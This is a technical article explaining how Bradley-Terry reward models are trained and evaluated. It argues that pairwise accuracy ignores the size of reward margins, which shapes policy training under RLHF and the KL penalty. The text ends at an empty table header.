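# Pairwise accuracy and the size of reward differences in Bradley-Terry reward models

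## How reward models are trained on comparisons and scored by accuracy

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and assigns the answer a number, the reward. Chatbot developers use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and no team of annotators could grade every answer a language model produces during training. Instead, annotators compare a limited number of answers, and the reward model learns from their choices and then scores the rest. Most reward models of this kind use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

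Researchers usually judge a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, which is the share of labelled answer pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Accuracy depends only on which reward is higher, so a model can score well even if the differences between its rewards are far too small, far too large or badly proportioned. The training that follows also uses the size of those differences.

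### From comparisons to a trained policy

The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect comparisons of answers and fit a reward model to them. Third, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In this third step, the language model is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result, and use preferences mostly for qualities that no program can check.

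An annotator typically sees a prompt with two answers and picks one. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that some projects also collect a rating of how strongly the annotator prefers the answer, or a ranking of four or more answers. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to reduce graded ratings to a chosen answer and a rejected one, so a pair that the annotator found nearly equal enters the training data in the same form as a pair with an obvious winner.

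A language model can replace the human judge. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, used one to compare answers for harmfulness. The model received a prompt, two answers and a multiple-choice question, based on one of 16 written principles, about which answer was less harmful. The probabilities it gave to the two options became the label. The team combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, fitted a single reward model to the combined set and trained the policy against it. Once the comparisons are labelled, the procedure is the same as in RLHF, so with either kind of judge the reward model can rank two answers correctly and still get the size of the difference between their rewards wrong.

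### The Bradley-Terry probability and its loss

The Bradley-Terry model supposes that every answer has a hidden positive strength, and that a judge picks answer 1 over answer 2 with a probability equal to answer 1's share of their combined strength. With strengths of 3 and 1, the judge picks answer 1 three times in four. Reward models work with the logarithm of the strength, which can take any value, and the probability becomes

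P(answer 1 preferred) = e^r1 / (e^r1 + e^r2) = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Here r1 and r2 are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, called the margin, so adding ten to both leaves it unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a single reward of 4, for example, therefore does not correspond to any particular probability that the answer is correct, and that getting such a probability requires a further step to convert the rewards.

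To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and give it a small output layer that yields one number. They then adjust its weights to make the average of this loss as small as possible over the training pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. When the two answers get equal rewards, the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls towards zero as the chosen answer's reward rises above the rejected answer's, and it grows roughly in proportion to the margin when the rejected answer's reward is much higher.

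Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer a reward of 2 and the rejected answer a reward of 1. The margin is 1, the predicted probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer is 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the rewards are 4 and 1 instead, the margin is 3, the predicted probability is 95%, and the loss is 0.05. Judges would be expected to prefer the rejected answer about one time in four at a margin of 1 and about one time in twenty at a margin of 3. Both margins count equally towards accuracy, as one correct answer each, and so would a margin of 0.001.

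Two reward models with the same accuracy can have very different average losses on a test set. For example, two models might each order 90% of pairs correctly, one with margins of size 0.1 on every pair, right or wrong, and the other with margins of size 3. Their average losses are 0.65 and 0.35. The first model's loss is higher because a margin of 0.1 gives the response it ranks higher only a 52% chance of being preferred, although its ranking is right 90% of the time. Developers therefore train on a loss that depends on the size of the margins, but the score they usually publish, accuracy, does not.

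### Why accuracy became the usual score

RewardBench, built by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, was the first public benchmark for reward models, and it scores them by pairwise accuracy. Each item consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately, and the item counts as a win if the chosen answer gets the higher reward. Accuracy is the percentage of wins, and random guessing gives 50%. The benchmark covers chat, safety and reasoning, and its first edition ranked more than 80 models.

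Lambert and colleagues point out that disagreement between annotators limits accuracy to 60 to 70% on older test sets, which are made up of ordinary human preferences. If annotators split 60 to 40 over a pair, even a perfect model of their preferences will miss the label 40% of the time. RewardBench therefore favours pairs with a checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug in one of two otherwise similar programs. These labels are more trustworthy, and they leave less room for the idea that one answer is only slightly better, since a good reward model should pick the verified answer every time.

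*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. Each prompt comes with one correct answer and three incorrect ones, and a reward model succeeds only if it gives the correct answer the highest reward, so random guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original benchmark, partly because of the new format and partly because the prompts are also new. Like pairwise accuracy, this best-of-four score depends only on the order of the rewards, not on the size of the differences between them.

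Accuracy is widely used largely because it is practical. It needs only labels for which answer is better, which is what most preference datasets contain. Grading the size of the margins would require a standard for the correct size. In experiments, researchers sometimes create one by treating the output of a separate, strong reward model as the truth, called a gold reward, but no such standard exists for real people's preferences. Accuracy also takes little compute, since measuring it doesn't require training a policy.

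Accuracy also allows comparisons between models whose rewards are on different scales. One reward model may spread its rewards between −2 and 2 and another between 0 and 40, so a margin of 1 would mean different things in each. When Malik and colleagues studied whether reward models favour text from related language models, they judged the raw rewards not comparable across models and converted them to ranks first. Accuracy avoids the problem in the same way, because any transformation that keeps the order of the answers leaves it unchanged. This makes accuracy a fair basis for ranking reward models, but it also means that accuracy can't detect anything such a transformation might distort.

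Accuracy also has a more principled defence. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that if the true reward can be observed only through comparisons, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists beyond the order it induces. On this view, a measure of order, such as accuracy, leaves nothing out. The Bradley-Terry model assumes more than an order, because it ties the size of each reward difference to how often one response is preferred to the other. How far real comparison data can support that assumption is a separate question.

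Researchers often describe a reward model by its accuracy and then use it directly in training. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy training, fitted a small reward model to 8,000 pairs and reported that it ordered 60 to 61% of its training pairs correctly. The researchers then froze the model and used its rewards in all their policy-training runs. Those runs depend on the reward values, and an accuracy of 60% gives very little information about them.

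Lambert and Pyatkin's team acknowledged the gap. They plotted the rewards that different models gave on the benchmark and found that the distributions had very different shapes. Few were bell-shaped, and even fewer were centred on zero. The team left it to future work to determine which shape best suits reinforcement learning and how well a benchmark score predicts usefulness in RLHF.

### Scale, spacing and calibration

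Complaints that accuracy "ignores magnitude" run together several different things. An invented example helps to pull them apart. Three reward models score the same answers, A, B and C, to one prompt:

| Reward model | A | B | C | Predicted preference for A over B | Predicted preference for B over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 | 1 | 0 | 88% | 73% |
| Doubled | 6 | 2 | 0 | 98% | 88% |
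| Bunched | 3 | 2.9 | 0 | 52% | 95% |

All three put A above B and B above C, so they have the same accuracy whatever the labels turn out to be.

Doubled differs from Baseline only in scale, a common factor that multiplies every reward, so the margin between A and B is still twice the margin between B and C. Bunched has the same range as Baseline but different spacing, meaning the relative sizes of the margins among answers to one prompt. Bunched gives A and B nearly equal rewards and C a much lower one, whereas Baseline gives A a clearly higher reward than the other two. Multiplying all of Baseline's rewards by a common factor cannot produce Bunched's spacing.

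Calibration is the agreement between predicted preference probabilities and observed frequencies. It therefore depends on the judges' preferences as well as the rewards. Suppose that judges prefer A to B 88% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Baseline is well calibrated on these pairs. Doubled is overconfident on both, even though its relative spacing is correct. Bunched is underconfident about A against B and overconfident about B against C.

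Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) tested the calibration of reward models by grouping pairs by margin and comparing the accuracy in each group with the Bradley-Terry prediction. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the predicted curve closely, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. According to the paper, this result is important because the same scores later serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested the calibration of all the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, using the same four-answer items on which the leaderboard measures accuracy.

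A reward model can be well calibrated on average and still give individual pairs the wrong margins. For example, a model could give a margin of 1 to every pair in some group, which predicts that judges will prefer the higher-scored response 73% of the time. If judges preferred that response 96% of the time on half of the pairs and 50% of the time on the other half, the observed average would also be 73%. The model would pass the calibration test despite giving the same margin to pairs on which judges nearly all agree and pairs on which they are evenly split.

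Spacing is harder to test, but one of the six parts of RewardBench 2 partly tests it. Its prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several correct answers. A model scores higher for ranking every correct answer above every incorrect one, and for keeping the margin between correct and incorrect answers larger than the spread among the correct ones. A reward model that gave "red" 5, "green" 2 and the wrong answer "brown" 1.5 would have the order right, but the gap between two equally good answers would be much larger than the gap between "green" and "brown". Multiplying all the rewards by ten would not change this part of the score, so it measures spacing independently of scale.

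*Constitutional AI* contains an early hint that the size of reward differences affects the trained policy. When the language model acting as judge reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues tried limiting the probabilities to between 20 and 80%, which helped slightly, and then to between 40 and 60%, which helped more. These limits change how strongly an answer is preferred, but not which answer is preferred. Under Bradley-Terry, a label of 60% corresponds to a reward margin of about 0.4, and a label of 95% to about 3. The team describe the improvement as a qualitative impression, so it is weak evidence. It also doesn't show which property was responsible, because the limit shrinks the margins, makes them more similar and changes the calibration all at once.

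Some uses of a reward model are unaffected by these differences. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, would pick A under each of the three models in the table. Policy training is affected because it changes an answer's probability by an amount that depends on how far the answer's reward is from the average. Since the three models have identical accuracy, we can't use it to determine whether scale, spacing or calibration makes a practical difference to the resulting policy, or whether anyone can measure the property that matters before paying for the training run.

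## What comparison data reveal about the size of a reward difference

One comparison shows which answer a judge preferred, but not by how much. Many comparisons of the same two answers also indicate the size of the difference, because judges tend to disagree more often when the answers are closer in quality. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference, or margin, equals the logarithm of the odds that one answer is preferred (the log-odds). If 75% of judgements favour answer A over answer B, the odds are 3 to 1 and the margin is log 3, or about 1.1.

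Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with unlimited data, minimising the Bradley-Terry loss gives the true preference probability, and so the true margin, for every pair that occurs in the data. This holds if some set of rewards reproduces every preference probability in the data and the reward model is flexible enough to represent that set.

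This condition is strict because reward differences add up. If A's reward is 1.1 higher than B's and B's is 1.1 higher than C's, then A's is 2.2 higher than C's, so judges must prefer A to C 90% of the time. Real preferences don't have to follow this rule. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four answers in which judges prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time and c to b 64% of the time. No set of rewards can produce this cycle. The paper divides the four answers into two groups and proves that the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the lower average reward to the group with the better average log-odds.

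When no set of rewards fits the true preferences exactly, training finds the set whose predicted preferences are closest to them. Pukdee and colleagues show that the distance it minimises is the KL divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between probability distributions. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data, so the choice of pairs affects the margins.

The fitted margin between two answers can depend on how often each pair is compared. Suppose that 60% of annotators always rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% always rank them C, B, A. Then A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 60 to 40. A 60% win rate corresponds to a margin of 0.41, but two such margins add up to a predicted 69% for A over C, so no rewards fit all three pairs exactly. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the fitted margin between A and B is 0.27. It rises to 0.37 if A–B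 and B–C comparisons are each ten times as common as A–C comparisons, and falls to 0.21 if A–C comparisons are ten times as common as each of the others. All three fits rank the answers in the same order and have the same accuracy.

### The zero point and the unit

The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards, so comparisons within prompts don't determine the zero point for each prompt, even when the model is exactly right. They therefore can't establish whether an answer with a reward of 3 to one question is better than an answer with a reward of 2 to another. Annotators would have to compare answers across prompts to establish that. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, set the zero points by convention, requiring the rewards for each prompt to sum to zero.

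The unit comes from the noise in the labels. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. Each answer has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each answer and picks whichever total is higher. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution with spread b, the probability of preferring A is

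P(A preferred to B) = σ((value of A − value of B) / b).

The probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another depends only on the ratio of the difference in quality to the annotator noise, so comparison data can't show whether a strong preference comes from a large difference or from little noise. A margin is therefore a difference in quality measured in units of annotator noise. If careful annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time and hurried ones do so 75% of the time, the fitted margin is 2.2 for the careful annotators and 1.1 for the hurried ones, although the answers are the same.

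If annotator noise is the same for every comparison, it affects only the scale of the rewards, which a developer can correct by multiplying them all by a constant. But annotators may well find some comparisons harder than others, and a single constant can't correct for that. If they are noisier on legal questions than on recipes, equal differences in quality will produce smaller reward margins for legal answers. If they are noisier on some pairs of answers to the same prompt, the relative spacing of the rewards for that prompt will change too.

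### Labels that never disagree

The margin is estimated from how often judges disagree, so it has no finite value when they all agree. If every judge prefers A to B, the loss is lower at a margin of 10 than at a margin of 5. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, prove that a reward model with no limit on its rewards can always lower the loss on such data by widening the margins. In practice, the length of training and any limits on the model's weights determine where the margins stop growing, so their size reflects these settings more than the answers.

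Data preparation can also remove disagreement between annotators. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, point out that typical datasets reduce several annotators' votes to a single majority label. In the four datasets they used, the majority option received between 63% and 84% of the votes on average, so the discarded minority was often large. Taking the majority is a sensible way to find which response people prefer, but it inflates the reward margin. Suppose that 60% of a large population prefers A to B. Labels from individual annotators imply a margin of 0.41. Majority labels from panels of five annotators favour A 68% of the time and imply a margin of 0.77, and the margin grows without limit as the panels get larger.

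Most reward models are trained on data without repeated labels. Sun, Shen and Ton contrast reward modeling with chatbot rankings, where there is plenty of data to fit a Bradley-Terry model. One ranking compared 130 chatbots in more than 1.7 million matches, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. A preference dataset with N answers often has only N/2 comparisons, because each answer appears once. Estimating each answer's reward separately would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

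The margin that best fits a single pair with one label is infinite, because all the evidence about that pair favors one answer. Margins stay finite because the reward model has to give similar answers similar rewards. If concise answers beat rambling ones in three quarters of the training pairs, a reward model that has learned only this pattern will assign a margin of 1.1 between any concise answer and any rambling one, even though judges might be nearly unanimous about some of those pairs and evenly split over others.

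Sun and colleagues prove that generalisation of this kind can recover the true margins as the amount of data grows. They assume that the true reward varies smoothly with a numerical summary of the text and that training comes close to the lowest possible loss. The guarantee is weakest for pairs in which one answer is strongly favoured, because a small error in a probability near 0 or 1 becomes a large error in the margin. Raising a predicted probability from 50% to 51% changes the margin by 0.04, while raising it from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.70. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in reward.

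### The curve between margins and probabilities

The logistic function is one of several curves, called link functions, that can turn margins into probabilities. If annotators' biases follow a normal distribution instead of a logistic one, the model is the Thurstone model, and its link is the cumulative normal curve (the probit link). With a linear link, the probability rises in a straight line with the margin until it reaches 100%.

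The table gives the margins that each link assigns to the same preference rates, rescaled so that a 60% preference has a margin of 1 under every link.

| Share preferring A | Logistic link | Probit link | Linear link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.4 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 11.3 | 9.2 | 4.9 |

All three links give the same order and nearly the same margins for moderate preferences. Their margins diverge where judges are almost unanimous, and this is a difference in spacing, since the rescaling has already removed any difference in scale. Moving from 90% to 99% agreement more than doubles the margin under the logistic link but adds less than a quarter to it under the linear link.

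Data can in principle identify the right link, because each link makes a different prediction when margins add up. If judges prefer A to B and B to C 75% of the time each, the logistic link predicts that 90% will prefer A to C, the probit predicts 91% and the linear link predicts 100%. The linear link would be easy to rule out, but distinguishing the other two would take more than 2,000 votes on A against C, even if both 75% figures were known exactly. Preference datasets with one label per pair have far too few votes on each pair to do this, so the logistic link is mostly a convention.

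Assuming the wrong link can make the trained policy worse. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) tested several learning algorithms on control tasks in which the simulated preferences followed a linear link while the algorithms assumed a logistic one. Most of them, including the standard method of fitting a reward model and training against it, performed significantly worse than when the assumption was right. ZPG also lost performance but still learned useful behaviour, because its estimates of the difference between policies had the right sign but the wrong size. The paper's own method uses only the sign and performed about as well in both cases. The mismatch in this test was severe, so a logistic model fitted to preferences from probit-like judges would probably lose less performance.

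### A mild preference or a divided population

When 60% of judgements favour A over B, the Bradley-Terry margin is 0.41, but two very different populations could produce that result. Everyone might slightly prefer A and choose it about six times in ten, or 60% of people might firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, with each person always choosing the same way. Training a policy to favour A suits everyone slightly in the first case, but in the second it suits the majority and may badly disappoint the minority.

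The Bradley-Terry model cannot distinguish disagreement between annotators from randomness in each comparison. Sun, Shen and Ton derive the model from annotators with fixed but differing opinions, and they note that randomness in the comparison itself leads to the same formula. Developers could tell the cases apart by showing the same pair to the same people more than once, or by asking how strongly they prefer their choice. A dataset with one anonymous label per pair contains neither repeated judgments nor preference strengths.

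Halpern and colleagues try to represent disagreement among annotators directly by replacing the single reward with a weighted set of reward functions. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the share of the weight on functions that rank A above B equals the share of annotators who prefer A. If 60% of annotators prefer A, for example, the functions that rank A higher have 60% of the weight. A developer can then train one policy per function and show users several answers, choose a policy to match a user's stated preference, or pick a policy at random according to the weights.

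In theory, a small set is enough, because the number of functions needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even with a single prompt and exact vote shares, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. The team therefore used an approximation that adds reward models one at a time, fitting each to the error left by the previous ones. They built sets of up to eight reward models from Llama-3-8B, an open language model. On all four datasets, two to four of these models matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single deterministic reward could.

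That comparison is weaker evidence against Bradley-Terry models than it sounds, because the single reward in it always predicts the majority's choice with full certainty. On a pair where 60% of people prefer A, that gives a squared error of 0.16. A Bradley-Terry model with a margin of 0.41 predicts 60% and has no error. The model's weakness appears later, when training uses that margin as if everyone slightly preferred A.

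The set of reward functions also doesn't determine which population produced the votes. Halpern and colleagues assume that each annotator has a fixed preference, so a mild preference shared by everyone would appear as a 60/40 split between reward functions. They also stress that infinitely many mixtures of annotators can produce the same vote shares, so no method can recover the real groups from pairwise comparisons alone. Their definition considers only how each function ranks the answers, so it doesn't constrain the size of any reward difference.

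### How the choice of pairs changes the margin

Developers often choose the pairs in a way that makes the labels cheap or clear, and this choice can determine the margins. Pukdee and colleagues' general analysis contains a revealing special case. If the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt come from two independent sources, the best-fitting reward of an answer, apart from the usual constant, is

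reward = log(probability of the answer among chosen answers / probability among rejected answers).

For example, a developer might take all the chosen answers from a strong language model and all the rejected ones from a weak model. The reward then measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak model to write a given answer, and it doesn't depend on how strongly any judge prefers that answer.

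Their paper on best-of-N data applies this result to a common recipe. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the developer pairs it with a rejected answer. In the simplest version, the rejected answer is a fresh sample from the same language model. When the model has very many possible answers, each of them rare, the formula gives approximately

margin between A and B = (N − 1) × log(F(A) / F(B)),

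where F is the share of the model's answers that are no better than the given one. Take an answer at the 90th percentile of quality and another at the 45th. Their margin is about 0.7 if N is 2, about 2.1 if N is 4 and about 10.4 if N is 16. The answers haven't changed, and the judge never makes a mistake in any of these cases.

The formula contains no measure of how much better A is than B. It depends only on their ranks among the model's answers, because the judge reported only which answer was best. If the developer switches to a language model that writes more answers between B and A in quality, the share of answers below B falls relative to the share below A, and the margin grows, although the order of the rewards remains correct.

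In practice, the rejected answer is usually either a random answer from the same batch of N or the worst one. It can then never beat the chosen answer, so the labels contain no disagreement and the margins have no natural limit. If the reward model's outputs are bounded, the fitted margins approach those fitted to independent samples as N grows.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of N on accuracy using answers from Llama-3.1-8B, judged by a strong reward model. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. Under the idealised formula, the first dataset implies margins 15 times as large as the second does, so reward models can reach the same accuracy from data that imply very different margins.

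### How training changes the margin

A reward model may also fail to reach the margins that its data imply. It computes the reward from the representation of a prompt and answer, a long list of numbers produced by the last layer of the underlying language model. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, calculated how strongly each training pair changes the reward model's weights. For the output layer, the size of the change is

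(1 − σ(margin)) × distance between the two representations.

The first factor is the prediction error, which is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the margin grows in the right direction. The second factor does not depend on whether the prediction is right. For the rest of the network, the same product of the two factors sets an upper limit on the change, if the network responds smoothly to changes in its weights.

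Two computer programs that differ only in a single fatal bug may have almost identical representations, so the pair has little influence on training even when the reward model prefers the faulty program. A refusal and a full answer to a dangerous request have very different representations, so that pair has a much stronger influence. Xie and colleagues measured this on the RewardBench pairs and found that the reasoning category, which includes code, had the smallest distances between representations and the weakest updates.

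Their remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's contribution to the loss by the distance between its representations, relative to a running average. In four experiments, with two base models and two training sets, it raised accuracy on the reasoning category by 3 to 8 percentage points and overall accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 points. In a further test with one of the base models, it also led to better answers in best-of-N sampling, as measured by a gold reward.

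If a reward model could match every preference probability exactly, this reweighting would not change the final margins, because each pair's best margin would stay the same. The improvement therefore suggests limits on training time or on what the model can represent. Both tests depend only on how the model orders responses, so they show that NormBT corrects rankings but not whether it brings the margins closer to the true log-odds.

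### The case for order alone

The margins depend on annotator noise, an assumed link function, the choice of pairs and the details of training, while most of these influences leave the order unchanged. One response is to stop requiring accurate margins. Sun, Shen and Ton argue in the published version of *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) that a reward model needs only order consistency, which means ranking answers in the same order as the true reward. They reason that the purpose of a reward model is to find good answers, and any transformation that preserves the order leaves the best answer on top. The Bradley-Terry model is also fitted to predict preference probabilities, which is a harder task than finding good answers requires.

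They support this with a proof that close agreement with noisy labels implies close agreement with the true order, as long as annotators make fewer mistakes when the true difference is larger. They also offer a simpler way to train a reward model. The developer splits up the pairs, labels each chosen answer a winner and each rejected answer a loser, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the prompt and the answer. The reward is the predicted log-odds that an answer wins against a typical opponent, so its size depends on which opponents the dataset contains.

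Sun and colleagues compared the classifier with the Bradley-Terry model in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets. A gold reward model supplied the labels, of which 5% to 38% were wrong. Each trained reward model then picked the best of 500 answers and was scored by the gold reward of its pick. The classifier generally did better, but the Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

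These experiments support the argument for best-of-N sampling, but they couldn't have revealed any harm that reward differences of the wrong size cause in other uses. The team chose this test partly because training a policy for each of the 12,000 set-ups would have cost too much. The other use they name is the contextual bandit, in which a system picks one action for each situation. Ranking the actions correctly is enough there too if the system simply takes the one with the highest reward.

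Luo and colleagues bound the regret of this kind of choice, meaning the true reward lost by taking the answer with the highest estimated reward. Without further assumptions, the bound shrinks with the cube root of the mean squared error in the rewards. If the best answer is nearly always clearly preferred, the bound shrinks almost in proportion to that error. The estimated margins can then be wrong without causing regret, unless an error is large enough to rank another answer first.

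Comparing answers with very different rewards can make it easier to learn which answer is better but harder to learn by how much. Annotators make fewer mistakes on these pairs, and Sun and colleagues found that comparing answers across different prompts, which tends to widen the reward differences, produced better reward models for best-of-N sampling. But these pairs have preference probabilities near 0 or 1, where the estimated reward difference is most sensitive to error.

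When a procedure averages rewards, the order of the answers is not enough to determine which policy scores higher. Take the answers A, B and C from the earlier table, and compare a mixed policy that gives A half the time and C half the time with a policy that always gives B. The Baseline reward model, with rewards of 3, 1 and 0, gives the mixed policy an average of 1.5 and the other policy 1. The Bunched model, with rewards of 3, 2.9 and 0, gives them 1.5 and 2.9. Both models put the answers in the same order, but the mixed policy scores higher under Baseline and lower under Bunched. A policy free to choose any answer would always give A. In actual training, the policy changes gradually and is usually penalized for moving away from its starting point, so it has to trade some answers against others, and those trade-offs depend on the reward margins.

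## How policy training uses the size of a reward difference

Policy training moves probability from some answers to others. When the policy has only two answers to choose from, the one with the higher reward gains probability, and the size of the reward difference determines how quickly. With three or more answers, the sizes of the differences can also determine whether an answer gains or loses probability. Both effects follow from the policy gradient, which most RLHF uses.

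### The policy-gradient update

A language model turns scores called logits into probabilities. In the simplest case, a policy chooses among a few complete answers to one prompt and has a separate logit z for each. The probability of answer i is

p_i = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all answers j).

This formula is the softmax function. A small increase δ in answer i's logit raises that answer's probability by p_i(1 − p_i)δ and lowers the probability of every other answer j by p_i p_j δ. The policy's expected reward V, which is the average of the rewards weighted by their probabilities, therefore changes by

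p_i(1 − p_i) r_i δ − (sum of p_i p_j r_j δ over the other answers) = p_i (r_i − V) δ.

The term r_i − V is the answer's advantage, its reward minus the policy's average reward. Policy-gradient training changes each logit in proportion to its effect on V, so an answer's logit changes by the product of the learning rate, the answer's probability and its advantage.

Suppose there are two answers, with probabilities p and 1 − p. The advantage of answer 1 is then (1 − p)(r1 − r2), and its logit moves in proportion to

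p(1 − p)(r1 − r2).

The logit of answer 2 moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. A margin of 1 therefore moves the logits a thousand times as far in one step as a margin of 0.001, although each counts as one correct pair in an accuracy score. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change how the logits move, so it doesn't matter that comparison data don't determine the zero point of each prompt's rewards.

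The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the two answers are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 1%. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) derive the same rule for policies that describe each answer by a list of features. In that setting, an answer's logit also moves when training reinforces answers with similar features. They prove that if two reward functions differ only on answers that are improbable enough at the start, the policies trained on them stay close for a given length of training. A wrong margin therefore matters most between answers that the policy writes often, but an accuracy benchmark counts every pair equally.

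A real language model has far too many possible answers to list, so the trainer samples some, scores them and adjusts the model's weights in proportion to each sample's advantage. The factor p_i needs no separate calculation, because probable answers turn up more often in the sample. As Lambert explains, REINFORCE Leave One Out (RLOO) estimates the average reward from the other answers sampled for the same prompt, while Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict it. PPO also stops moving an answer's probability further in the favoured direction once it has changed by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, since the batch was drawn. This limits the effect of a very large margin within one batch, but the next batch can move the probability further.

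An invented example shows what the rule implies. A prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with gold rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the policy starts with a probability of one third for each. Four reward models score the answers:

| Reward model | Rewards for A, B, C | Pairs in the right order | Advantages at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 3 of 3 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Model 2 | 2, 1.9, 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.7, 0.6, −1.3 |
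| Model 3 | 20, 10, 0 | 3 of 3 | 10, 0, −10 |
| Model 4 | 2, 0, 0.1 | 2 of 3 | 1.3, −0.7, −0.6 |

Model 1 reproduces the gold rewards. Model 2 has the right order but the wrong spacing, model 3 has the right relative spacing but ten times the scale, and model 4 puts C slightly above B. Although models 1 and 2 rank the answers the same way, the first update leaves B's logit unchanged under model 1 and raises it almost as much as A's under model 2.

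If training continued without limit and without a penalty, this policy would eventually choose A every time under any of the four reward models, because all four give A the highest reward. The margins matter because training stops earlier or a penalty limits how much the policy changes.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) explains that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and that training with rule-based checkers can often do without it. The trainer maximises

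expected reward − β × KL divergence from the starting policy,

where the KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's answers, of log(new probability / starting probability). The weight β sets how costly it is to move.

The update rule leads directly to the optimum. The penalty has the same effect on the logits as replacing each reward by

r − β × log(new probability / starting probability).

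Training stops changing the policy when every answer has the same penalised reward, because all the advantages are then zero. Solving for the new probability gives

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(r / β),

where the symbol ∝ means that the probabilities still have to be rescaled to add up to one. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, give the same formula and point out that nobody can sample from this policy directly, since the rescaling requires a sum over every possible text. Researchers can approximate it without any training, however. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) takes 8,192 sampled answers per prompt and reweights them by the exponential of their rewards.

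For two answers, the formula implies that

new odds of A against B = starting odds × exp(margin / β).

If reward differences are accurate Bradley-Terry log-odds and 75% of judges prefer A to B, the reward difference between A and B is log 3. Training with β = 1 then multiplies the policy's odds of writing A rather than B by 3, which equals the odds that a judge prefers A. Training with β = 0.1 multiplies the policy's odds by 3^10, or 59,049.

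A small β therefore magnifies errors in the margin. In the previous section's example, the pair's margin rises from 0.41 to 0.77 when majority labels replace individual ones. At β = 0.1, the true margin multiplies the odds by 58 and the inflated one by about 2,100. Changing β can't fully correct this, because taking a majority inflates the margins of different pairs by different factors.

Adjusting β, the weight on the KL penalty, can fully correct for multiplying every reward by the same factor. The optimal policy depends on r and β only through r / β, so multiplying all rewards by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. If a developer switches to a reward model whose rewards are all ten times as large, making β ten times as large recovers the old optimum. Without a KL penalty, the reward scale acts like a learning rate. Optimisers such as Adam largely cancel this effect because they divide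 each update by the recent size of the gradients.

### Four reward models at the same KL divergence

Reward models on different scales need different values of β for a fair comparison. One way to choose them is to give every optimal policy the same KL divergence from the starting policy. In the next table, the third column gives the optimal policy's probabilities when β is set to make this divergence about 0.266. The last two columns give the results when β is 1 for every model.

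| Reward model | β for equal KL | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected gold reward | Expected gold reward at β = 1 | KL divergence at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
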